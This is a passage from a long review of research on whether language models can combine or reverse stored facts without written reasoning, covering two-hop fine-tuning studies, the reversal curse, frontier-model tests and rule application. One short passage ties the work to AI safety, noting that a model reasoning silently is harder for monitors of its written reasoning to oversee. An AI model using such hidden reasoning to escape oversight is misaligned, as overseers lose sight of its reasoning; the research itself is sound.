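When the two facts shared a training document, however, Llama 3 8B gave some correct direct answers about sets for which it had seen no two-hop question. Such a document might contain questions about whom several people are married to and where those spouses were born, with the marriages answered first. The model also gave some correct direct answers when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, mixed in random order with facts from ten other sets.

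When both facts appear in the same training document, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model inferred it. If "Russ" and "Showing" occur in the same text, next-token training can link them without using Hay. Adding details about the people's heights and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Adding the facts from three other sets lowered accuracy, and adding ten sets lowered it to chance, although the loss remained better than chance.

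In an online discussion, a reader suggested that the model might just be associating names with cities from the same document. One of the researchers agreed that success in this setting "probably doesn't count as true reasoning" and wished they had compared it with guessing among the names in the document. The reader then repeated the version with three other sets and got about 25% in one run, against about 5% in the paper. The reader took this as a sign of real inference, but a model that remembered the document and picked one of its four birthplaces at random would also score 25%.

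### One new fact and one old one

Balesni and colleagues then asked questions that combined a new fact with one the model already knew from pretraining, its initial training on general text. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, is Scala. Then they asked who created her favorite language or when it was released. The model had to recall that second fact itself, and no text could have linked it to her because she is invented.

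The researchers trained three separate models on each of 17 such datasets, which had around 20 invented facts each. Across 63 types of question, the models recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. If they had combined the facts they recalled perfectly, they would have answered about 64% of the two-hop questions correctly (0.99 × 0.65). They answered about 20% directly, roughly a third of that. Accuracy varied widely with the type of bridge entity and the type of answer.

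The training differed from that for the 693 sets. It used no paraphrases and made 20 passes over the data at a lower learning rate. In preliminary tests, the researchers found that these differences did not explain why the mixed case worked and the fully invented one failed.

The paper was originally titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, with a subtitle stating that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The mixed case shows that this is not true in general, and the paper is now called *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. One of the researchers conceded in the discussion that they may have "over-updated a bit" on unexpected results. They had been looking for something as consistent as the reversal curse, in which models fail to answer strict reversals.

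They now conclude that an experiment's design can make a model look worse or better at inference than it is. They were interested in the question because of AI safety, since people can monitor a model's reasoning more easily if the model has to write it down. The failure on invented facts and the success on mixed ones don't settle how far that holds, and they recommend testing directly whether monitors catch misbehavior by AI agents.

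### People who appear in no combined sentence

If a model can combine an old fact with others but not a new one, the reason may be the text from which it learned the old fact. To control all of that text, Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained small models from scratch for *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Each person also had one friend and one enemy.

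The researchers divided the people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friend and enemy. The training text included ordinary biographies of everyone, in five wordings each. For one group, the exposed people, it also included statements that combined two facts, written as sentences or as RDF, a data format that puts an item, a relation and a value in labelled fields. Some statements named the friend ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") and others did not ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford").

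After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people. They tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group, always with direct answers. The main results are for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters:

| Text added for the exposed people | Two-hop, exposed | Two-hop, unexposed | Recall, unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
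| Single facts in RDF | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences without the friend's name | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Sentences with the name | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| RDF without the name | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| RDF with the name | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| RDF with and without the name | 69% | 1% | 48% |
| Sentences with and without the name | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Sentences and RDF, with and without the name | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All of these formats | 71% | 1% | 80% |

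Some formats lowered recall for the unexposed people because combined statements took up 70% of each training batch, leaving less room for biographies. Missing facts explain much of the failure in the row with 40% recall, but they can't explain it in the first row, where the model recalled 97% of the facts and answered 1% of the two-hop questions. A model built like Llama 3 showed the same pattern, scoring at best 78% for exposed people and at most 2% for the others.

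The high scores for exposed people are weak evidence that the model can combine facts, because those questions required only recall. The training text had already stated that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, so the model could recall the friend's birth city even if the question never came up in fine-tuning. With formats that always named the friend, the model had to connect the parts of the statement differently, and the score stayed at 2%.

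A separate analysis supports this reading. With the best format, the model correctly answered 76% of the two-hop questions about exposed test subjects, but only 60% of those for which it could recall both single facts. If it had been answering by first recalling who the friend was, it should have done better where it could recall both facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions, such as one about the birthday of a friend's enemy, stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people from the added text, but no reusable way of combining facts.

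Fine-tuning did not make up for a lack of combined statements in pretraining. LoRA training on two-hop questions brought accuracy to 8% for the exposed group and left it at 1% for the unexposed group. Full fine-tuning brought the exposed group to 99%, but the model's recall of the unexposed group's biographies fell to 1%.

### Whether exposure is necessary

Karmim and colleagues conclude from these results that a model can combine facts about people directly only if it saw people in combined contexts during pretraining. If this means that every person in a question must have appeared in such a context, the mixed case contradicts it, because Nadia Hassan-Virtanen appeared only in statements of her favorite language and the models still got a fifth of the two-hop questions right.

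Both experiments fit a narrower claim, that a model may need practice using the second fact in combinations before it can combine it with a new one. Ordinary text often refers to Scala indirectly and then says something about it, so a model may have had practice using Scala's creator as the second of two facts. For Karmim and colleagues' unexposed people, neither fact had ever been part of a combination, because all their friends and enemies were unexposed too. The study has no question that leads from an unexposed person to an exposed one, which would be the closest match to the mixed case.

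Zhang and colleagues did test that arrangement, in their small transformer trained on symbolic facts. New combinations of its facts were of four types, which can be set beside the experiments on invented people:

| First fact practised in combinations | Second fact practised in combinations | Result on new combinations | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All correct eventually | – |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training | New fact about Nadia, old fact about Scala |
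| Yes | No | Near chance | – |
| No | No | Near chance | The 243 invented test sets; the unexposed people |

On this account, a model can use a newly learned fact as the first step of an inference but not as the second. The knowledge-editing results of He and colleagues, reported above, support this only indirectly, because editing a fact is not the same as fine-tuning on it. GPT-J reached about a third of the two-hop score that its recall allowed when the edit changed the first fact, but only about a fifteenth when it changed the second. Balesni and colleagues did not test an old first fact with a new second one, although one of them mentioned that Jiahai Feng had run an experiment of this kind.

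For the boat register, it would then matter when the model learned each fact. If the owner's town were real, the model might be able to name the country it is in, since only the fact about the owner would be new. The model would be much less likely to say correctly where the Marrow's owner lives, because both facts come from the register.

Some evidence goes against this simple rule. In the discussion of Balesni and colleagues' work, a researcher who had done related experiments with invented facts reported that the first fact had to appear as the first step of some other two-hop question, and the second fact as the second step of another. Practising only the second fact was not enough. In the same experiments, a model needed about twice as many parameters to learn the two-hop questions as to learn only the single facts, as though it had to store each fact twice, once for each position. If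 so, Nadia's favorite language should not have worked as a first step, and real facts must differ from invented ones in some further way.

A reader in the same discussion suggested that a model may form a general representation only of items with many connections. Scala, for example, occurs in thousands of contexts, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject. The reader later trained small models on sets of six linked items, such as a country, a color and an animal. One of them, Pythia, learned to supply the other links from 12 of the 30 possible directed links. The experiments were informal, and the links form closed sets with more than one route to an answer.

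The published experiments can't separate the two explanations, because a real bridge entity has both many connections and facts that ordinary text uses as second steps. Researchers would have to vary these one at a time, for example by giving an invented language dozens of properties without putting any of them in a sentence that combines two facts.

### What small models can show

Researchers who train a model from scratch know exactly what text it was trained on. Karmim and colleagues know that no training text combined facts about their unexposed people, whereas nobody can rule out that some text in Llama's training data combined facts about Scala. Training from scratch also lets researchers train for as long as they like. Karmim and colleagues trained their models for hundreds of passes over the data, so the low two-hop scores do not come from stopping too soon.

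However, such models are trained only on biographies, so they can learn to combine facts only from combined statements about the same 50,000 people. Their failure shows that these statements, in nine formats, did not teach a small model a general method, but it leaves open what a model might learn from a large and varied body of text.

Karmim and colleagues argue that a larger model would not help, because extra parameters do not supply a missing training signal. In their tests without combined text, models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all had 1% two-hop accuracy for unexposed people. But the argument assumes that the signal must come from text about the same people, and the mixed case gives reason to doubt that. They acknowledge that related facts appearing together in long natural documents might replace deliberately combined statements. Their experiment could not test this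 possibility.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to ordinary training, with models of up to 8 billion parameters trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens of general text. The test puts all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences each give a person's birth year, three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and a seventh asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

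Most models stayed close to that figure. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of their advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. These models did not have to recall anything, so even the ability to connect one fact to the next without writing out the steps seems to develop late in training. A failure at the scale of GPT-2, or even at 8 billion parameters, is therefore a poor guide to what the much larger leading models can do.

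### Recent frontier models

Tests of the strongest models use real facts because the models already know them. Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two-hop questions about real facts. Many scored zero in most question categories when they answered directly, even though the researchers counted only questions for which the model knew both facts.

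Newer models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, published around the beginning of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt built chains of questions that are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. Each begins with a question whose answer is a number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death, and that number is needed to find another fact. For example, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium? Greenblatt chose the question types so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. With written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, and it knew 99.7% of the single facts.

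For direct answers, Greenblatt tried the questions both alone and followed by filler, which was a count from 1 to 300:

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. No model did much better than chance with four hops. The filler gives the network more tokens at which to compute hidden states before it answers. It can't contain the bridge entity, because it is the same for every question. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as the filler did.

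The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are a little uncertain because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply for the model and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning might have gone unreported, but he put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which left little room for unreported reasoning.

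Another of his tests shows that the hard part is a lookup that depends on an earlier result. In 2023 Leo Gao had predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning, and proposed two questions to check. The easier one is to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. A model can look up both numbers at the same time because the question names uranium and Euler. The harder one is to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, so the model needs the sum before it can look up the element.

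Opus 4.5 answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts and the harder one in none. On larger sets of similar questions, it scored 85.7% when it only had to add the numbers from two facts and 7.3% when it then had to use the sum to name an element. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. Both models could therefore usually recall two facts at once, but they had difficulty using the result of one step as the starting point for another.

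How familiar the facts are also matters, but the effect differs between models. On a selection of better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* (2026), Rohan Subramani gave it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 24 questions, each at least 20 times, and told them to answer with their first token. OpenAI's records showed no reasoning tokens in any of the replies. Several of the questions are versions of a single chain, which ends by counting the letters in an inventor's surname and naming the element with that atomic number. The inventor is the one after whom a capital city's airport is named, and the versions differ in how they identify the city:

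| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a lookup to the one above, and Astra's accuracy drops each time. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage at most four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three. He wrote the questions and chose these examples himself, so the percentages cover only a handful of chains, not two-hop or five-hop questions in general. Astra may also have skipped steps in some of the chains. He suspects that Astra's design helps, because it passes hidden states through the same layers more than once, but OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general ability.

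The strongest models no longer have much trouble combining facts when the prompt supplies them. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of every fact it might need and repeated the tables along with the question. It then followed two or three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100% on a lookup task with up to ten links, which the prompt most likely also supplied.

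These results show that language models can sometimes chain stored facts without writing out the steps. They are much weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because neither Greenblatt nor Subramani taught the models anything new. Every fact in their questions came from pretraining, where it was connected to many others and may already have served as the second step of an inference. The largest model known to have failed on two newly taught facts is GPT-4o, from 2024. Testing whether the newer ability extends to a company's own records would require repeating the experiment with the 693 invented sets on a model such as Astra.

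## Reversing a fact and reasoning from categories

A strict reversal involves only one stored fact, so the model has nothing to combine. Anyone who knows that the Marrow's owner is Ines Tarn can also say which vessel Ines Tarn owns. A language model fine-tuned on the first statement may do no better at naming her vessel than if it had never seen the fact.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They state that when a model has learned sentences of the form "[name] is [description]" and a prompt gives the description d, the model's probability for the correct name, P(name | d), is no higher than its probability for a name picked at random. This claim is stronger than saying that the model answers wrongly, because a model could answer wrongly even if training had slightly raised the correct name's probability.

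The researchers used invented people such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". The training text gave the name first for 30 people and the description first for another 30. For a further 30 it used both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be turned round. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings per order. The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, gave these results on new wordings:

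| Order in the training text | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. Across four model sizes with three runs each, statistical tests detected no difference between the probabilities the models assigned to the correct name and to a random one. A dataset more than ten times as large did not help, and Llama-7B failed in the same way.

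In another experiment, Llama models learned instructions for answering questions. They gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when the instructions had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", but less than 7% of the time when the form was "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", even though the training data included 1,000 examples of such instructions being followed. Yet models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem is with knowledge stored in their weights.

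Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect in real facts. GPT-4 could name 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity in 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the accuracy gap for those pairs is 67 points (100 minus 33), not 46 (79 minus 33). This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning results because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 may also have declined some questions about private individuals, but Llama models that had not been trained to decline such questions showed the same pattern.

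### Recalling the name or recognizing it

A model that can't produce "Daphne Barrington" might still recognize that the two sentences are equivalent. To find out, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the same invented people and added multiple-choice questions with four options in the prompt. Guessing would score 25%. The results for Llama 3 8B are typical:

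| Order in the training text | Question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model almost never produced the name when given the description, but it usually picked the correct name from a list. Lin and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is more likely a failure of backward recall than a failure to understand that a sentence and its reversed version mean the same thing.

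The last row is stranger because the model could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" without help, but did little better than guessing when it had to choose among four names. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start recalling a fact from a name. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, and the models began that fact with a name in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. If the training text gave the description first, a model that starts with a name has to recall the fact backwards. In one such case, a model wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed the symphony and chose him, but the composer was Uriah Hawthorne.

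The same tendency explains the success in the second row. With four names in the prompt, the model can recall each name's description in the trained direction and compare it with the one in the question, so its success doesn't show that it has stored the reversed fact. Association alone can't account for the whole pattern, because a model that only associated names with descriptions seen in the same sentence should have done equally well on the description-first facts.

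### Why training strengthens one direction

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, traced the failure to the way training changes the weights. The simplest case is a model that reads one token and predicts the next from a table of numbers Θ. The table has a row for each token the model may read and a column for each token that may follow. The probability of B after A is

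p(B | A) = exp(Θ_AB) / Σᵥ exp(Θ_Av)

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss for the training pair "A, B" is −log p(B | A). One training step with learning rate η makes these changes:

- Θ_AB rises by η(1 − p(B | A)).
- Θ_Av falls by η p(v | A) for every other token v.
- All the other rows stay as they were.

The reverse question depends on Θ_BA, which is in row B, and the step did not change that row. If row B started with zeros and the vocabulary has 800 tokens, p(A | B) stays at 1/800 however long the model trains on "A, B". Training on other pairs in both directions doesn't help, because it changes only the rows for those pairs.

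The same argument applies to chaining two facts. Learning that A leads to B changes row A, and learning that B leads to C changes row B. Answering "What does A lead to in two steps?" directly requires a high value of Θ_AC, but neither fact raises that value, and the first lowers it slightly. If the model writes out its reasoning, it can use row A to produce B and then row B to produce C, relying only on values that training has raised. Zhu and colleagues call the property behind the reversal failure asymmetry and the one behind the chaining failure intransitivity.

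They prove both for a transformer with one layer, under restrictive assumptions. Each entity and each relation is a single token, a sentence has only three tokens, and the weights start at zero. The proof assumes that the entries of the table can change independently. In the reversal proof, the prediction also depends only on the entity, not on the relation in the middle of the sentence.

To test whether the result holds beyond these assumptions, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer network on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than uniform random guessing on the 60 reversals. Its weights showed the predicted asymmetry. Changing the loss to reward both directions equally would create a different problem, because a model that learned "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

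In real networks, the table's entries can't change independently, because the network computes them from smaller matrices that many entries share. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, show that this can make reversal possible. They analyze a one-layer network whose table is a product of two matrices. Among the tables that fit the training data, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which favors simple structure. With only the forward facts, that table gives every candidate for the reversed answer the same value. If the training data also map each entity to itself, as in "The name of Alice is Alice", the correct candidate gets the highest value. The proof assumes that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

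Their test on Llama 3.2 1B used 100 invented couples. With the forward facts alone, the model reversed none of them. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" made no difference. When they added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times, the model reversed about 50%. Accuracy was almost 100% when the names were one-token numbers and 10% when they were three tokens long. It also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. Accuracy was 55% at the best value and 12% at the lowest one tried. The reversal curse is therefore not an absolute limit of next-token training, but avoiding it depends heavily on name length and weight decay, and requires someone to know in advance that "wife" reverses "husband".

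### One fact or two entries

Wang and Sun (2025) ask in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* why a network doesn't store both directions as a single fact. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a brain or network joins scattered information into one whole. A reader who learns one fact about the city that hosted the 2024 Olympics and another about the center of the French Revolution attaches both to Paris. Wang and Sun suspect that transformers do this poorly.

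Wang and Sun first gave each entity its own learnable list of numbers in place of a written name. They trained networks on many facts in both directions and others in only one, then tested them on the missing reversals. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct entity always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Networks with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98. When Wang and Sun instead gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, standard networks got 0.0% of the reversals right.

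The one-layer network succeeded under different conditions from those in the proof by Zhu and colleagues, which its success seems to contradict. Wang and Sun trained on thousands of entities for three million steps and represented each entity with only 768 numbers. The network therefore could not adjust every pair of entities separately, which probably led it to learn a general rule for reversing facts.

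Wang and Sun propose two reasons why names make reversal harder. One is that the network represents an entity inconsistently. It represents the entity in its lower layers when the name is in the input and in its upper layers when it predicts the name, and training does not force the two representations to match. As a result, what the network learns about Ines Tarn when her name is the answer may be unavailable when her name is in the question.

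The other is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs another. Let a and b be the representations of two entities, and α and β the activations in the layer that produces them. If L is the loss, a training step with learning rate η changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the correction that a needs. The second comes from the correction to b, and it disappears only if the two sets of activations don't overlap. Similar names tend to produce overlapping activations, so learning a fact about Ines Tarn could disturb what the network stores about Ines Tarrant.

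To test this account, they altered the network to follow the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), in which a network predicts an internal representation instead of the next token. Lower layers turn a name into a representation of the entity, and upper layers predict the representation of the entity that answers the question. Training moves the prediction closer to the correct entity and away from others in the same batch. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.864 in the shallowest version to 0.230 in the deepest. Accuracy fell further when more entities shared each first name or surname. Both declines would be expected from entanglement.

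Widening the network helped a little. Replacing part of the lower layers with a memory layer, which gives each name almost its own storage, helped much more. Adding a memory layer to a standard next-token network did not help, so separating the entities is useful only once the network represents each one consistently.

The altered network also solved arithmetic puzzles that depend on reversal. If it has stored that X equals 5, Y equals 3 and X plus Y equals Z, it can add the numbers to get 8, but it must then attach 8 to Z before it can use Z in another sum. On puzzles with about 400 to 6,500 facts, the network scored higher than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two 2025 models that had the facts in the prompt and could reason in writing. However, there were only 20 puzzles of each size, and Wang and Sun had trained their network for this task. They acknowledge that the design requires knowing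 where in the text each entity's representation forms. The memory layer also assumes one name per entity, so it would have trouble with an entity that has two.

Other training methods let models answer reversed questions without joining the two directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes training on reversed text as well as the original. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studies training that hides parts of a sentence and has the model fill them in. On the invented celebrities, Gemma 3 4B reversed close to 0% of the facts after ordinary next-token training. A model of the same size reversed 45.0% when each training example began with a partly hidden copy of the sentence. BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4%. If the training never hid the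 entity that the reversed question asks for, accuracy was 0% for both methods.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the hidden states for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart. A simple classifier could not reliably tell such pairs from certain pairs of different facts, which for Gemma included pairs with nothing in common. The models appeared to have stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the entries may still be linked in a more complicated way.

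### Categories in invented words

Reversal is one of several inferences that Lampinen and colleagues tested in the study of fine-tuning and in-context learning introduced earlier. They wrote three of their datasets in nonsense words:

| Dataset | Training text | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in 10 examples | Choose between the correct reversal and its contradiction |
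| Syllogisms | 69 examples, each with two premises | Choose among six statements about two of the terms |
| Categories | 2,200 short documents about 110 categories | Rephrasings, reversals, syllogisms and held-out categories |

The 110 categories follow a real hierarchy of animals and objects. Dogs become "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony", so the text may state that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. The model should conclude that gruds are rony. A wrong option might be "gruds are zept", where "zept" is true of some other category in the text, so the model can't find the answer just by choosing a word that fits the sentence.

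Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on this information with putting the same text in its prompt. For the largest datasets, they put only one in eight documents in the prompt, because the documents repeated some facts and very long prompts lowered accuracy. In both cases, they took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, without showing it the options.

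They also used the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiment. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model reversed nearly all the facts. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero, although guessing among four names would give 25%. It always chose names it had learned to produce after a description. Lin and colleagues found much higher multiple-choice scores, but their test put the names in the prompt, where the model could use each one as a starting point.

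Putting the text in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning for the nonsense comparisons. The nonsense words may be part of the reason, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered accuracy when the text was in the prompt. For syllogisms, fine-tuning beat chance, but putting the premises in the prompt worked much better.

### A valid syllogism and an invalid look-alike

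A score above chance on syllogisms doesn't mean that the model is following logic. Take this valid argument about boats:

> All luggers are sailing boats. All sailing boats are wind-powered. Therefore all luggers are wind-powered.

If every lugger is a sailing boat and every sailing boat is wind-powered, then every lugger is wind-powered. A model that had only learned to associate "lugger" with "sailing" and "sailing" with "wind-powered" would reach the same conclusion.

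The next argument has a similar pattern of words, but it is invalid:

> All luggers are sailing boats. Some sailing boats are racing boats. Therefore some luggers are racing boats.

In a harbor with two sailing boats, a lugger that never races and a racing dinghy, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The same associations lead from "lugger" through "sailing" to "racing", so a model that works by association accepts this argument as readily as the valid one. It would get full marks on a test made up only of arguments like the first.

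Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such associations may explain the fine-tuned model's partial success. This is plausible because each training example opened by naming all three terms and contained both premises, so the model could link the outer terms directly, as it could with Russ and Showing when both facts shared a document. The syllogism scores are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning lets a model reason from categories it learned in separate documents.

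### Reversals with help from other facts

Fine-tuned models don't fail at every reversal. On the 110-category dataset, the model did better than chance after fine-tuning alone on reversed statements, such as inferring "gruds are a type of abmes" from "abmes include gruds". Other trained facts probably helped, as in the earlier example of eagles and their wings. In terms of the table Θ, sentences such as "gruds are rony" had already trained the row for "gruds".

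A strict reversal has no such route, because the description "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" appears in the training text only after Daphne Barrington's name, so nothing the model has learned leads from the film to her. Training on a rich body of facts can therefore raise the score without teaching the model to reverse them.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) describe the general pattern in *Latent learning*, arguing that a model usually applies what it learned in training only when the current task cues it, explicitly or through an association. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right places, so they had learned locations they had no use for at the time. By contrast, next-token training on "The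 Marrow's owner is Ines Tarn" prepares a model mainly for questions that start with the Marrow.

The held-out categories lacked this help. For each one, the training text gave only the parent category, and the test covered everything that follows from it. For example, if a new animal is one of the abmes, it must be rony. Accuracy on these questions remained low after fine-tuning, which fits the view that much of the accuracy elsewhere came from the other facts.

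However, putting the text in the prompt barely improved the result, so the difficulty is not specific to knowledge stored in the weights. Part of the difficulty may come from the test itself, because the prompt contained only one in eight of the documents, and the single fact about a category could have been missing unless several documents repeated it.

### Adding inferences to the training data

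A model that draws conclusions well from text in its prompt can write them down as training data. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In the local version, a language model received one sentence at a time and generated rephrasings and reversals, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". In the global version, it received the whole training text along with one document and listed everything that followed from combining that document with the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the original text and the generated statements.

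This augmentation improved accuracy on all the datasets of facts. On the celebrities, it brought fine-tuning close to the nearly perfect score the model got with the text in its prompt. On the categories, fine-tuning with the augmentation often did better than putting the text in the prompt, and the augmentation also helped with rephrasings of trained facts. The global version was generally slightly better than the other version. The held-out categories remained difficult.

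Augmented training worked better when the researchers made each sentence a separate example, possibly because a restatement is easy to predict when the original fact is in the same document, so the model learns little from it. Without augmentation, splitting the documents this way sometimes lowered accuracy.

If the generated text states that zax are shorter than trillips, a question about that is a recall question. A model made the inference while writing the training data, and fine-tuning only had to store the result. The gain is useful to someone who wants correct answers, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model has become better at inferring things from its weights.

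All these results come from one family of models, and they varied with model size. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, putting the category text in the prompt did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms, but augmented fine-tuning still did better than plain fine-tuning.

### A small test on procedures

Lampinen and colleagues also tried teaching a procedure instead of facts. They invented an operation on formulas, the "derivatoid", that looks like taking a derivative but follows different rules. For instance, 35ˣ becomes x³⁵, sin(x) becomes meep(x), and the product of two functions u and v becomes v·u + du·dv, where du and dv are their derivatoids. Applied to 35ˣ · sin(x), the rules give

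sin(x) · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep(x)

The model received worked examples either in fine-tuning or in the prompt. The test combined functions in ways the examples did not, although each function had appeared in some other combination. With only a few examples, prompting worked better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew, while prompting results changed little. The model did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, so here it could recombine functions from the examples. However, the scores measure overlap with the correct formula, so a nearly correct answer earns most of the credit.

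The researchers then added a short note to each training answer, such as "This looks like a Exponential function multiplied by a Trigonometric function." With eight training examples, the notes improved accuracy when they came before the answer but not when they came after it, even though the model had trained on the same information in both cases. The fine-tuned model probably benefited from writing out a step before answering, rather than from storing the procedure in a more usable form.

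## Applying stored rules, definitions and regulations

Lampinen and colleagues invented "derivatoid" rules for rewriting any formula. A bylaw is harder to use because it covers only some cases, so a model has to check every condition before applying it.

### From the rule to the boat

The last two sentences of the boat register can be written as

lugger(x) → class B(x)

class B(x) ∧ after dusk ∧ ¬moored(x) → two lamps(x)

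where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Suppose the port has one more bylaw: "Moored vessels must carry one lamp after dusk." Someone fine-tunes a model on all six sentences and asks how many lamps the Marrow must carry after dusk, first when it is sailing and then when it is moored. The answers are two and one.

| Step | Marrow sailing | Marrow moored | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the rule | Class B vessels carry two lamps after dusk unless moored | The same | Remembering "two lamps after dusk" without the exception |
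| Find every other rule that bears on the case | None | Moored vessels carry one lamp | Overlooking the one-lamp bylaw |
| Match the definitions | The Marrow is a lugger, so it is class B | The same | Not connecting "lugger" with "class B" |
| Check conditions and exceptions | After dusk, not moored: the two-lamp rule applies | After dusk, moored: it does not apply | Reading "unless moored" as "if moored" |
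| Carry the interim conclusions forward | Two lamps | One lamp | Noting that the boat is moored and still answering "two" |

Without the extra bylaw, one could infer from the register that the two-lamp rule doesn't apply to a moored boat, but not how many lamps the boat needs. A model that answered "none" would be treating an exception to one rule as permission to go without lamps, when another rule might require them.

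The sailing question alone is a poor test. A model that has forgotten the exception still answers it correctly. So does a model that associates lamps and dusk with the number two but has never inferred that the Marrow is class B. Both models get the moored question wrong. A model that reverses the exception gets both questions wrong.

If the prompt includes both the rules and the facts of the case, any mistake the model makes must come from finding or applying the rules, not from missing knowledge. Interpreting a test of rule-following therefore requires knowing whether the rules were in the prompt.

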